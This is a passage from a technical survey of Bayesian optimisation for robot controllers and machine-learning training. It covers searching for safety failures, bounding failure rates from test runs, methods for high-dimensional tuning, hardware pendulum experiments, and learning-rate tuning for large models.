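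Searches on hardware can benefit from a similar division of labour. In *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) improved such a controller on a real robot in 32 trials, including 15 initial trials. As Stenger and colleagues note, a tuned controller may keep the theoretical guarantees of its structure. For those guarantees to hold, the search range must include only parameters that the proof covers.

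### Searching for a failure

When engineers cannot prove that a policy is stable, they can try to find a run that shows it isn't, which they call falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that falsification needs fewer assumptions than a proof, because it needs only one bad run and does not have to search every state.

Bayesian optimisation can look for that bad run by keeping the tuned policy fixed and varying the conditions, such as the starting state, the friction or the sensor errors. Each run returns a safety margin, which is positive if the run was safe, and the search looks for the lowest margin.

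A graded margin shows how close a successful run came to failing. Suppose a run of x' = −x + x³ is safe if |x| is below 1 at time 1, so the margin is 1 − |x(1)|. Starts of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 give margins of 1, 0.79 and 0.40. All three runs are safe, but the margins fall as the start moves outwards, which suggests testing starts beyond 0.9.

*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) extended this to safety rules with several parts. In one example, a drone must fly below 3 metres when its battery is under 30%. The rule holds if the battery level b is at least 0.3 or the height h is below 3, so the margin is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h). A rule that joins two requirements with "and" uses the minimum instead.

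The maximum has a kink where one part overtakes the other, and a smooth Gaussian process fits kinks badly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each part separately and combine the lower confidence bounds with the same maximum or minimum that combines the parts. They next test the conditions with the lowest combined bound. On a simple test function, this method converged to the minimum in about five rounds in all 15 repeats. A single Gaussian process for the whole margin took more than 35 rounds, and in five repeats it never reached the minimum.

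The researchers then tested a neural-network policy trained by reinforcement learning to move a simulated arm to a target. The search varied the target position, a shift in the starting position and a shift in the starting velocity, each with two coordinates, for six numbers in total. A run failed if the arm both missed the target and rotated unnecessarily. Each method had 200 runs, and the researchers repeated the comparison ten times. The search with separate models consistently found the most failures, while random testing found none in three of the ten repeats.

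A bad surrogate can make the search worse than random testing. This happened when a single Gaussian process modelled the whole margin for a policy that drove a simulated car up a hill. With separate models for the parts of the margin, the search found far more failures than random testing.

Ghosh and colleagues also searched for failures in a task with 100 inputs, the successive sensor readings of a car braking for an obstacle. Their search found more failures than random testing, although Gaussian processes usually work poorly with so many inputs. The task was probably easy to model, since any reading that places the obstacle too far away tends to delay the braking. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system that looks for failures in robot policies, does not yet use Gaussian processes to guide its search. It describes them as a natural next step that would require approximations when there are eight or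 more inputs.

A failure found in simulation proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, and engineers can try to reproduce it on the machine. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the combined lower bound is positive under all the conditions considered, the policy is safe under all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. But the theorem needs an upper limit on the norm of each part of the margin, and, as with SafeOpt, nobody has a reliable way to set one. Without that limit, how strongly an unsuccessful search supports the policy's safety depends on how accurate the surrogate is.

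### Counting independent runs

Random testing finds fewer failures, but it can put a limit on how common they are. Suppose a fixed policy fails each run with an unknown probability p. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 60 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be 1%. If the rate were above these bounds, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. In the arm experiment, 200 random runs found no failure, which bounds the failure rate at 1.5%. A policy within that bound can still have failures that a guided search could find.

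Establishing a small bound on the failure rate takes many runs. On the pole-balancing arm, 300 two-minute runs would take ten hours, far longer than the first search. Showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails would require about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to the range of conditions that the test runs sample, so it no longer applies if the machine later starts further out than it did in the tests. Tests can also miss rare failures within that range. If the starts for x' = −x + x³ are spread evenly between −1.01 and 1.01, about 1% of them diverge, and a test of 60 runs would include no diverging starts 55% of the time.

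Trials from the search should not count as part of the test, because they covered many different configurations and the optimiser chose each one using earlier results. A cautious optimiser can avoid violations by staying close to settings that have already worked. In the follow-up on the double pendulum, Hirt and colleagues say that violations were rarer than their theory allowed partly because the search often tested the interior of the safe region. The 3 violations in 400 trials therefore measure how cautiously the search behaved, not the failure rate of the controller it recommended.

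Choosing the winner after seeing the results adds a further bias. Suppose 20 configurations each fail 10% of the time, and each runs 30 times. A configuration chosen in advance has a 4% chance of recording no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 records none is 58%. Applying the formula to that one would give an upper bound of 9.5%, which is below its true failure rate.

Runs from a search for counterexamples can't be used to estimate the failure rate either, because the search is designed to find bad conditions. If 20 of its 200 runs fail, the failure rate in normal use could be far below 10%. The remedy in both cases is to fix the configuration, decide in advance how many runs to do, and draw new conditions for them at random. The runs should also be spread over different days and conditions, because 300 runs in one afternoon share the same floor and state of wear.

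### Evidence for language-model agents

Lyapunov functions do not apply to language-model agents, which have no equilibrium and no equations from which to check whether V falls. For an agent that repairs software, the number of failing tests would not work as V, because a good repair can break several tests before it fixes them, and nothing guarantees that the number will fall.

Only the program around the model can provide guarantees that hold for every parameter setting. A limit of 50 steps ends every run, whatever the temperature or instruction text. A sandbox can also keep the agent away from files outside the project, if the sandbox has no flaws and the search cannot change its settings. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not make its repairs correct.

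Searching for failures carries over well because it only requires being able to run the agent. A Gaussian process can guide the search if the conditions are numbers, such as the length of the bug report or the share of commands that time out. There is no natural distance between two wordings of a request, so a search over wordings needs either a numerical representation of the text or a different optimiser. A graded margin, such as the number of steps left when the agent finished, also helps, because a plain pass or fail gives the search little guidance.

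The mathematics of the 3/n bound is unchanged. If an agent completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without deleting a file it should have kept, the 95% upper bound on such deletions is 1% of tasks. The tasks must be independent and representative of the agent's future work. Bugs from a single project tend to resemble each other, so 300 of them provide less evidence than 300 from different projects. The bound does not cover attacks, because someone who writes a malicious bug report is not choosing tasks at random. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, the count must start again.

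## Large parameter spaces

Most of the searches described so far tuned between 2 and 15 parameters, and Frazier recommends the method for fewer than 20. Policies can have many more, such as the 6,392 weights of a linear policy for a simulated humanoid robot. At that size, finding the best configuration in the whole range can take more trials than anyone could run. Improving a configuration that already works takes far fewer trials, and most published successes with hundreds of parameters are probably improvements of this kind.

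### Why distance weakens the model

A Gaussian process learns about an untried configuration only from nearby trials, and each extra parameter adds distance. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random configurations averages 1/6 in each parameter, or d/6 in total. With the same lengthscale ℓ for every parameter, the squared-exponential correlation at that distance is

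exp(−d / 12ℓ²).

| Parameters | Typical distance | Correlation with ℓ = 0.5 | Lengthscale that keeps the correlation at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 1.83 | 0.001 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.54 |

The search also can't rely on a few trials happening to fall close together. With 100 parameters, the squared distance between two random trials has a mean of 16.7 and a standard deviation of only 2.0, so almost every pair is about equally far apart. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) measured how many trials it takes before some are close enough for the model to correlate them. With a lengthscale of 0.5, it takes about 3,000 trials for 18 parameters, while for 24 parameters even 5,000 trials are effectively independent under the model.

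Hvarfner and colleagues proved that, when the trials are uncorrelated, expected improvement favours points near the best trial over the edges of the range, where uncertainty is greatest. Researchers had previously blamed poor results with many parameters on searches that kept testing those edges. If the best score so far beats the prior mean by one prior standard deviation, the next trial must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with the best one. At a lengthscale of 0.5, that puts it within a distance of 0.55, whereas random configurations of 100 parameters lie about 4.1 apart. The search therefore stays near its best early trial, wherever that happened to be. Trials at the edges do occur, but they happen because the fit sometimes gives a parameter a very long lengthscale, which makes the model's uncertainty low even at that parameter's edge values.

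One possible remedy is to increase the lengthscale in proportion to √d, which keeps the typical correlation at 0.51 for any number of parameters (last column of the table). However, this makes the strong assumption that no single parameter matters much. With 100 parameters and a lengthscale of 3.54, for example, moving one parameter across its whole range leaves a correlation of 0.96.

### The worst case

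Longer lengthscales help only if the true function is that smooth, and no method can do well on every function. Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give a lower limit on the number of noisy trials. It covers all functions whose norm, the measure of size and roughness in SafeOpt's guarantee, is at most B. Suppose a method gets within ε of the best score on every such function, with some fixed probability. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, it needs at least on the order of

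(σₙ²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν)

trials, which grows as (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) when ε shrinks.

*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) gives an earlier derivation that shows where the two factors come from. It considers a function that is flat except for one bump about ε high. The kernel's smoothness and the limit B determine how narrow the bump can be, and the range has room for about (B/ε)^(d/ν) such bumps side by side. The search has to check every place the bump could be, and in each one it takes about σₙ²/ε² trials to tell the bump from the noise.

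The Matérn-5/2 kernel has ν = 2.5, so halving the regret multiplies the number of trials by 2^(2 + d/2.5). That is a factor of 12 with 4 parameters, about 1,000 with 20, and about 4 trillion with 100. Functions that suit the squared-exponential kernel are smoother, and their limit grows only as (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(d/2). With 20 parameters, reducing the regret from 0.1B to 0.05B multiplies this expression by about 56.

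These formulas leave out constants that depend on d, so we cannot use them to predict how many trials a particular machine needs. But known algorithms come close to the limits, so a better algorithm would not remove the exponential growth.

### Why ordinary problems can be easier

Trials on the worst-case function give no clue to where its peak is until one lands on it. Real tuning problems are usually easier. Many parameters may have almost no effect, or the effects of different groups of parameters may add up. Good configurations may fill a sizeable region, with scores that improve steadily towards it. The tuner may also already have a working configuration and want only to improve on it.

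A given machine may not have these helpful properties. On the walking robot Fox, for example, only about 1% of the configurations produced walking. Each standard remedy for large spaces relies on one of these properties and works badly without it.

### Assuming a simpler function

A random embedding assumes that the score varies along only a few unknown directions. The software draws a random matrix A with d rows and k columns, sets θ = Az, and searches over the k numbers in z. Suppose there are 100 parameters, but the score depends only on the sum θ₃ + θ₇. With k = 1, this sum equals (a₃ + a₇)z, so a single random line reaches every value of the sum unless a₃ + a₇ is zero.

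The bounds cause trouble when a₃ + a₇ is small, because z must then be large, and other parameters may leave their allowed ranges before z is large enough. The tuner also has to guess k, since the true number of directions is usually unknown, as Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske note in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (2020).

Sparse priors assume that only a few individual parameters matter. The best-known example is SAASBO, which David Eriksson and Martin Jankowiak introduced in 2021. Its prior favours lengthscales so long that a parameter contributes almost nothing to the distance, unless the scores provide strong evidence that it matters. If 5 of 100 parameters remain, the typical correlation at a lengthscale of 0.5 is 0.19, the same as in a five-parameter problem.

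SAASBO averages over many plausible sets of lengthscales, which makes it slow. In *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (2026), it ran on a graphics processor but was limited to 500 trials on the large problems, while other methods got 1,000. On the 6,392-weight humanoid problem, it needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory available.

Additive models, like the one Wang and colleagues used for the electric motor, assume that the score is a sum over small groups of parameters. If 100 parameters fall into 50 independent pairs, the surrogate only has to learn 50 functions of two parameters.

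However, this requires knowing the pairs, and there are about 10⁷⁸ ways to choose them. Fröhlich and colleagues report that in practice the software samples some groupings at random and keeps the best. A policy's parameters also tend to interact. For a mass on a spring with x'' = −kx − cx', the damping c that stops the motion fastest without overshoot is 2√k, so the best value of one gain depends on the other. In a neural network, the effect of a weight depends on the weights in the layers before and after it.

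Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, write that such assumptions rarely hold outside artificial test problems. Their own results suggest that this is too harsh on the sparsity assumption. They compared SAASBO, which assumes sparsity, with TuRBO, a popular local method, on five benchmarks with 100 to 6,392 parameters. SAASBO was clearly ahead on two and about level on the other three, with half as many trials.

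### Searching close to a good configuration

TuRBO (trust-region Bayesian optimisation) restricts the search to a box around the best configuration so far, without assuming which parameters matter. The box grows when trials bring improvements and shrinks when they don't. Points in a smaller box are closer together, so their correlations are higher. With 100 parameters and a box of side 0.2, the typical correlation at a lengthscale of 0.5 rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.26, which makes a short lengthscale usable again.

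Within the box, TuRBO creates candidates by copying the best configuration and changing each parameter with probability 20/d, so about 20 parameters change per candidate. It then picks one candidate by Thompson sampling. The method relies on a series of local improvements leading to a good configuration. If the first box lies in a poor region, the search may end there.

Gradient-based local search follows the slope of the score. Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe point out in *Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* that reinforcement learning often estimates this slope from random changes to the policy, which gives noisy estimates. The slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process, so the surrogate can predict the slope at the current configuration, with its uncertainty. Their method, GIBO, runs the trials that give the most information about the slope, takes a step, and repeats.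 It assumes that the score is smooth nearby, and it has to estimate all d components of the slope.

*NeST-BO* (2025) also estimates the curvature, which it uses to choose the length of the step and correct its direction. With 888 parameters, the curvature matrix has 394,716 distinct entries, far too many to learn from a thousand trials. For problems of this size, the paper uses a variant restricted to subspaces. On three smaller control tasks with 12 to 16 parameters, the full method reached the lowest average cost in the fewest trials.

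### Longer lengthscales

Hvarfner and colleagues changed only the prior on the lengthscales in the ordinary method. They gave each lengthscale a log-normal prior with a mean of √2 + log √d and a standard deviation of √3 on the log scale. Its most probable value is about 0.2√d, which is 2.0 for 100 parameters. At that value the typical correlation is 0.14 for any d. The prior is also very wide, with a median of 4.1√d, so the fitted lengthscale can be very different if the data support it.

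This small change gave better results than several specialised methods on problems with up to thousands of parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the specialised methods had all worked because they reduce the variety of functions the model allows, whether by discarding directions, splitting the function or shrinking the region. A longer lengthscale does this without singling out any parameter or region. It still fails on a function that changes quickly in many parameters at once.

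### Why the simple method works

Later papers mostly accept that the ordinary method can do well with many parameters, but they disagree about why. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, February 2025) attributes much of the earlier failure to numerical problems. The software fits lengthscales by following the gradient of the likelihood, starting from a default value such as 0.69. With 1,000 parameters, a Matérn-5/2 kernel with that lengthscale gives a typical pair of trials a correlation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. A small change in the lengthscale then has no measurable effect on the likelihood, so the gradient is practically zero and the lengthscale stays at its default.

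Papenmeier and colleagues showed this with functions of 1,000 parameters whose true lengthscale was 0.5. Maximum likelihood left the lengthscale at its starting value. With the scaled prior, the lengthscale moved to the prior's peak when there was one data point, and to a compromise between the prior and the data when there were ten. The prior therefore helps partly by giving the fitting procedure a gradient to follow where the likelihood is flat. Maximum likelihood with a longer starting lengthscale did about as well on their benchmarks without a prior.

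The acquisition function has a similar problem. It is flat far from all the trials, so climbing from a random starting point there makes no progress. Taking the logarithm of expected improvement only partly fixes this. Hvarfner and colleagues also added starting points by copying the best 5% of configurations and altering about 20 parameters in each, much as TuRBO does. Papenmeier and colleagues found that when lengthscales are short and there are many parameters, the method behaves like local search with these copies and like random search without them. They attribute good results at around 1,000 parameters to local search rather than to an accurate surrogate.

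Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tested how little the surrogate needs to represent. Their paper, which first appeared in December 2025, replaces the usual kernel with a linear one, so the model is a form of linear regression. An ordinary linear model performs terribly, because its predictions and its uncertainty both grow towards the edge of the range, and the next trial always lands on the boundary. In two of their benchmarks, nearly every parameter went to one of its limits. Their remedy is to rescale the parameters to a vector z and map it onto a sphere before applying the linear kernel:

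P(z) = (2z, |z|² − 1) / (|z|² + 1).

All points on a sphere are equally far from its centre, so moving outwards no longer brings any gain. With 1,000 trials per search, this version matched the best existing methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters. Adding terms up to the fifth power made almost no difference.

A linear model of the humanoid policy has 6,393 coefficients, more than six times the number of trials, so the data cannot determine them. A search can still improve the policy locally. If it explores 1,000 random directions out of 6,392, the steepest combination of them is on average about √(1,000/6,392) = 0.40 times as steep as the true slope, ignoring noise. This gives no information about distant regions, and Doumont and colleagues call true global optimisation "all but impossible" when there are only about as many trials as parameters.

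Locality may also explain why such a crude model is good enough. On random configurations, the linear models generally predicted worse than the squared-exponential one. But when Doumont and colleagues fitted the models to 400 trials from a real search and predicted the next 100, all of them were about equally accurate. Those trials lay close together, and a smooth function is almost linear over a small region. The ordinary linear model also predicted well on this test, yet it fails when used to guide the search. The paper does not explain why the mapping matters so much when it hardly changes most points.

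The experiments of Yun and colleagues only partly supported the claim that a linear model is sufficient. The spherical linear kernel beat the squared-exponential one on a route-planning task and on the humanoid. It was clearly worse on a car-design problem (a mass of 247 against 218) and on tuning a classifier with 388 settings (an error of 11% against 6%). Yun and colleagues used four repeats and chose trials in batches of 20, whereas Doumont and colleagues used at least ten repeats, so the results are not directly comparable. The best kernel probably depends on the problem.

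In October 2026, Tang, Muthyala and Paulson questioned fitting a separate lengthscale for each parameter in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*. For the usual kernels, the likelihood depends on the lengthscales only through the scaled distances between pairs of trials. Ten trials form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some changes to the lengthscales leave the likelihood exactly the same but can still alter the predictions for new configurations. The pairs outnumber 888 parameters only after 43 trials, and 6,392 parameters only after 114. Even then, the data may constrain some lengthscales only weakly.

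Their alternative is to fit one lengthscale for all parameters. A search with this shared lengthscale often beat an otherwise identical search with separate lengthscales, even on test functions whose true lengthscales differed. Separate lengthscales did better when the differences were very large. This does not contradict Stenger and colleagues' advice to use separate lengthscales on hardware, because a search over four gains that starts with eight trials already has 28 pairs of trials from which to estimate the four lengthscales.

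### Walking policies in simulation

Several of these papers test their methods on simulated robots with linear policies. Such a policy has no hidden layers and sets the torque for each joint to a separate weighted sum of the sensor readings. The humanoid has 376 readings and 17 joints, so its policy has 6,392 weights. The four-legged Ant has 111 readings and 8 joints, so its policy has 888. *Acquisition for Spherical-Linear Bayesian Optimization on the Cube* (2026) adds two smaller tasks, the one-legged Hopper with 33 weights and HalfCheetah with 102.

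Yun and colleagues give final scores for both of the larger robots, and higher scores are better. Each search had 1,000 trials, except SAASBO, which had 500.

| Method | Humanoid (6,392 weights) | Ant (888 weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential kernel, scaled prior | 503 | −779 |
| Matérn-5/2 kernel, scaled prior | 510 | −810 |
| Ordinary linear kernel | 435 | – |
| Spherical linear kernel | 638 | −660 |
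| Cylindrical kernel (BOCK) | 670 | 152 |
| TuRBO | 449 | – |
| SAASBO | 449 | – |
| Kernels proposed by a language model during the search | 763 | – |
| All weights set to zero | – | 1,000 |

The humanoid scores differ enough to suggest that the kernel matters, although with only four repeats the order of neighbouring methods is uncertain. All the scores are low. The standard task gives 5 points for each time step that the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps. If the benchmark uses that reward, the best policy in the table fell within about 150 steps, while a robot that stood still throughout would have scored about 5,000.

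The Ant results are worse. A policy with every weight at zero, which sends no torque to any joint, scored 1,000, presumably because the standard task gives 1 point per step for staying upright. Every Gaussian-process search finished far below that after 1,000 trials. Yun and colleagues dropped Ant from their main comparison because its rewards make it unsuitable for comparing kernels, but the result is still a serious warning for anyone tuning a robot.

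*NeST-BO* reports that its subspace variant did best on Ant, while TuRBO and the scaled prior barely improved on their starting values. Ranking first on Ant means little unless the method also outscores a robot that stands still. A search that includes the all-zero policy among its first trials can never recommend anything that scored worse. This is an easy precaution for any policy with an obvious safe setting.

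### Improving on a start

Fröhlich and colleagues tested how much a good starting point helps. They drew 50 random functions and began each search at a distance of 0.3 from the optimum, with parameters ranging from −1 to 1. With two parameters, local search had no significant advantage over ordinary search. With five, ordinary search spent around 100 trials exploring before it concentrated on the region around the optimum, while local search improved from the beginning. The test favours local search because every start was close to the best configuration, but engineers often have such a start from a simulation, a demonstration or a standard design calculation.

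Their method adds one condition to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It allows a trial only where

σ(θ) ≤ γs,

where s is the prior standard deviation of the score and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a squared-exponential kernel, the first trials must lie within 0.54 lengthscales of the start. Each new trial reduces the uncertainty around it, so the allowed region grows. The condition resembles SafeOpt's expanding safe set, but it has no performance threshold and gives no guarantee of safety. In return it needs no grid, so it works with many more parameters.

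In a simulated test, a seven-jointed arm threw a basketball at a hoop. The policy had 112 parameters, 16 for each joint, and started from a planned movement similar to a human demonstration. The cautious search was the only method whose average score rose steadily throughout. TuRBO found slightly better throws in the end, but its early ones were much worse. On a real arm, poor early trials would cause wear and possibly damage, so the cautious search might still be the better choice.

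### Real machines

The same paper, published at a conference in 2021, contains the hardware experiment with the most parameters that Stenger and colleagues know of. The machine was a Furuta pendulum, a free-swinging rod on the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. The policy was a neural network that had to keep the rod upright while the arm followed a smoothly varying angle. It first learned to imitate a stabilising controller from 30 seconds of simulated data. Bayesian optimisation then adjusted only the weights of the last layer on the real machine. If the network had the same 64 hidden units as the ones in the paper's simulated tasks, that was 65 parameters. (The robot-arm policies that Röfer and colleagues adjusted had up to 70, but with a random forest as the surrogate.)

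Fröhlich and colleagues repeated the search ten times and compared it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples configurations from a normal distribution and gradually adapts that distribution. The cautious search consistently did much better, on average during the search and at the end. CMA-ES with its widest sampling made the pendulum unstable so often that it nearly damaged the machine, so the full comparison used a narrower setting. Each trial lasts at most 20 seconds, so 100 trials take about half an hour.

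This is good evidence that the method can improve dozens of parameters on a real machine in a practical number of trials. It does not show that Bayesian optimisation can train a neural network from scratch, because the imitation stage had already supplied the hidden layers and a working policy. The experiment also left out ordinary Bayesian optimisation and TuRBO, whose early trials were too unpredictable for the hardware, so it shows an advantage over CMA-ES but not how much of that advantage came from the cautious condition.

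An earlier study on a Furuta pendulum shows how much the choice of parameters matters. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020) compares a search that adjusted the feedback gains directly with one that adjusted the entries of a linear model, from which a design calculation produced the gains. With four state variables and one motor, the first search had 4 parameters and the second had 20, although both could change only the same four gains. The search over gains, with the paper's automatic choice of range, consistently beat the starting policy within about 10 trials. The search over the model did not improve on that policy within the budget, which the paper attributes to the number of parameters.

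Most engineers avoid the difficulty by tuning fewer than ten parameters, and only 5 of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed used a local method. The simulated benchmarks usually have more than 100 parameters and often allow 1,000 trials. On the pole-balancing arm, 1,000 two-minute trials would take 33 hours of continuous running, not counting resets and repairs. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of what a search can achieve with the 20 to 100 trials typical on a machine.

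A local search can make a walking gait faster, but it will probably not find a better, different gait, because the agent may fall over with every configuration in between. Extra trials won't necessarily solve this. Stenger and colleagues warn that such methods depend heavily on where they start. If several plausible starting policies exist, it makes sense to give each a few trials before choosing one to improve.

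## Tuning the training of large models

The pole-balancing arm could complete 25 trials in under an hour. When each trial requires training a large model, a team may be able to run only one or two at full size, so it has to do most of the search on smaller models and shorter runs.

### What the search sets

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. The search varies the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. The learning rate determines the size of each step, and a schedule raises or lowers it during the run. The batch size is the number of examples used to calculate each step. For a language model, the data mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each source, such as web pages, books or code. In reinforcement learning, reward weights determine how much each goal counts towards the reward.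 As in the arm experiment, the score used to compare runs must not depend on the reward weights being searched.

A few numbers can usually describe these choices, which suits a Gaussian process, but each trial is slow and expensive. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the main phase of a large training run often lasts weeks or months. Running 50 such trials one after another would take years, even with unlimited money.

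### What the price of two full runs can buy

Suppose a full-size run takes 1 unit of compute, a small proxy run takes 0.01, and the team has 2 units. It could train two full-size models and keep the better one, or it could use 1 unit on 100 proxy runs and the other on a full-size run with the best settings from those runs.

The second plan works only if proxy scores predict full-size scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the two across randomly chosen configurations, and assume that both are normally distributed. On average, the better of two random full-size runs beats the mean by 0.56 standard deviations, and the configuration with the best of 100 proxy scores beats it by 2.51ρ at full size. The proxies are therefore the better choice if ρ is above about 0.22, and with ρ = 0.9 their expected gain is four times that of the two full-size runs. The exact proxy scores don't matter as long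 as they rank the configurations in the same order as the full-size scores. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) gives this as the reason that predictions from the proxy-based method RegMix are judged mainly by rank correlation across model sizes.

Some errors don't average out, however. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a proxy that uses a hundredth of the full model's compute might have a tenth of each. According to a formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted, the best learning rate for the full-size model is then only 0.27 times the proxy's. A team that copied the proxy's best learning rate would set it almost four times too high, however many proxies it had run. With the compute for 100 proxies, the team could instead run 70 proxies and three larger models, each using a tenth of the full model's compute. These runs could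 show whether the best setting changes as the model grows.

### Cheap trials on AlphaGo

Some settings take effect only after training, so a team can tune them without retraining the model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes tuning between 3 and 10 settings of the search that chooses AlphaGo's moves. In each trial, AlphaGo played with new settings against a fixed version of itself, and the score was its win rate.

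The first attempt varied one setting at a time and used 1,000 games per value. With 400 graphics processors, each value took 6.7 hours, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. Bayesian optimisation used only 50 games per trial, which takes about 20 minutes on the same hardware. A win rate p from 50 games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), or about 7 percentage points when p is near 50%. The Gaussian process took each trial's standard error as an input, so it did not have to assume equal noise everywhere.

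In two design rounds before the match, tuning raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. Tuning how the agent divided its thinking time gave a 66.5% win rate against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds per move. The best settings were very different from those the team had found by hand, and some interacted so strongly that the team could not have found them by adjusting one or two at a time.

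Two of AlphaGo's settings controlled the balance between its network's evaluations and the results of fast simulated games. One set the balance at the start of a game, and the other set how quickly it changed from move to move. Good combinations lay along a diagonal ridge, and this correlation made the two settings hard to tune together. The team replaced the starting balance with the balance at move 150, which removed the correlation.

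Chen and colleagues did not try another optimiser, and a win rate against an earlier version does not measure strength against other players. Still, the gains were large enough for DeepMind to use the tuned version in the match. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation for AlphaGo Zero, and that AlphaZero kept the same settings.

### One surrogate for several model sizes

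When every trial requires training, a multi-fidelity search can combine cheap, less accurate runs with expensive, accurate ones. The surrogate then predicts the score from both the configuration θ and the model size m. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, use the kernel

k((θ, m), (θ', m')) = s² exp(−|θ − θ'|² / 2ℓ²) × [c + (1 − m)^(1+δ) (1 − m')^(1+δ)],

where m runs from 0 for the smallest model to 1 for the largest. The fit estimates c and δ along with the lengthscale and the signal variance.

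This kernel is equivalent to writing the score as

J(θ, m) = g(θ) + (1 − m)^(1+δ) h(θ),

with independent Gaussian processes g and h. The function g is the full-size score, and h is the error that comes from using a small model. At the same configuration, the smallest and largest models have a correlation of √(c/(1 + c)). If c = 4, this is 0.89, and a noise-free proxy run removes 80% of the uncertainty about the full-size score. Repeating the proxy can't remove the other 20%, because each repeat includes the same h.

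Chen, Ouyang and colleagues choose each trial by dividing its max-value entropy rating by its cost. If a full-size run would give five times as much information as a proxy but cost 100 times as much, the proxy's rating per unit of cost is 20 times higher. As further proxy runs provide less new information, the larger models begin to rate higher. In the experiments, the search used almost entirely the smallest models at first, then a mix of sizes, and mostly the largest by the end.

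*Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of training steps as a third input. The kernel is a product of three squared-exponential kernels, one each for the data mixture, the model size and the number of steps. The next run is the one with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost. This rule is slightly odd because it scores a small run by how much the small model itself is expected to improve on the best score so far, rather than by how much the run would help predict the full-size model's performance.

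They also measured how well small runs predict the results of large ones, using 472 training runs of models with between 20 million and 1 billion weights. A predictor given half of the largest runs explained 68% of the variance in the other half's loss on scientific papers. Adding runs with 700 million weights raised this to 92%, but adding all the smaller runs as well raised it only to 93%. The most useful proxies were therefore close to the target in size, and these also take the most compute.

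### Stopping runs early

A search can also save computing by stopping poor runs early. Suppose four full-size configurations each train for a quarter of the normal length, which together takes as much computing as one full run. The better two continue to the halfway point, which takes another half a run, and the best one continues to the end, which takes a final half. The team has then compared four configurations with the computing needed for two full runs. Hyperband, a popular method, repeats this procedure with several different starting lengths, because nobody knows beforehand how soon a poor run can be recognised.

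Four candidates are still very few, so with this budget it makes sense to stop small runs early too. Yen and colleagues compared three ways of using the same amount of computation to gather data for their predictor. The predictor explained 69% of the variance in final losses with 16 full-length runs, 77% with 22 runs at two-thirds length, and 82% with 32 runs at less than half length. A single run also provides a score at every intermediate length without extra training, whereas training a large model gives no direct information about a smaller one.

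Early scores can mislead when the search varies the learning rate. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, the best learning rate falls as training data grows. Comparing runs at a tenth of their full length would therefore favour a rate more than twice the best one for the full run.

### Rules that replace the search

If the best setting changes with model size in a known way, a team can tune a small model and calculate the setting for the large one. Width, the number of units in each layer, is the best-understood case. Each unit sums signals from every unit in the previous layer. The common optimiser Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. The same learning rate therefore changes the sum about twice as much in a network twice as wide.

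The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, cancels this effect. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the rule, which divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width and scales the initial weights to match. Widening the model from 256 to 4,096 divides that learning rate by 16, and the narrow model has about 1/256 as many hidden weights. µTransfer, the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), tunes the narrow model and converts the result, so the full-size model needs no search over these settings.

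Zhou and colleagues compared µTransfer with a simpler approach. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, and tried seven learning rates. The loss was close to a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, so a few runs were enough to locate each minimum. They then fitted

best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

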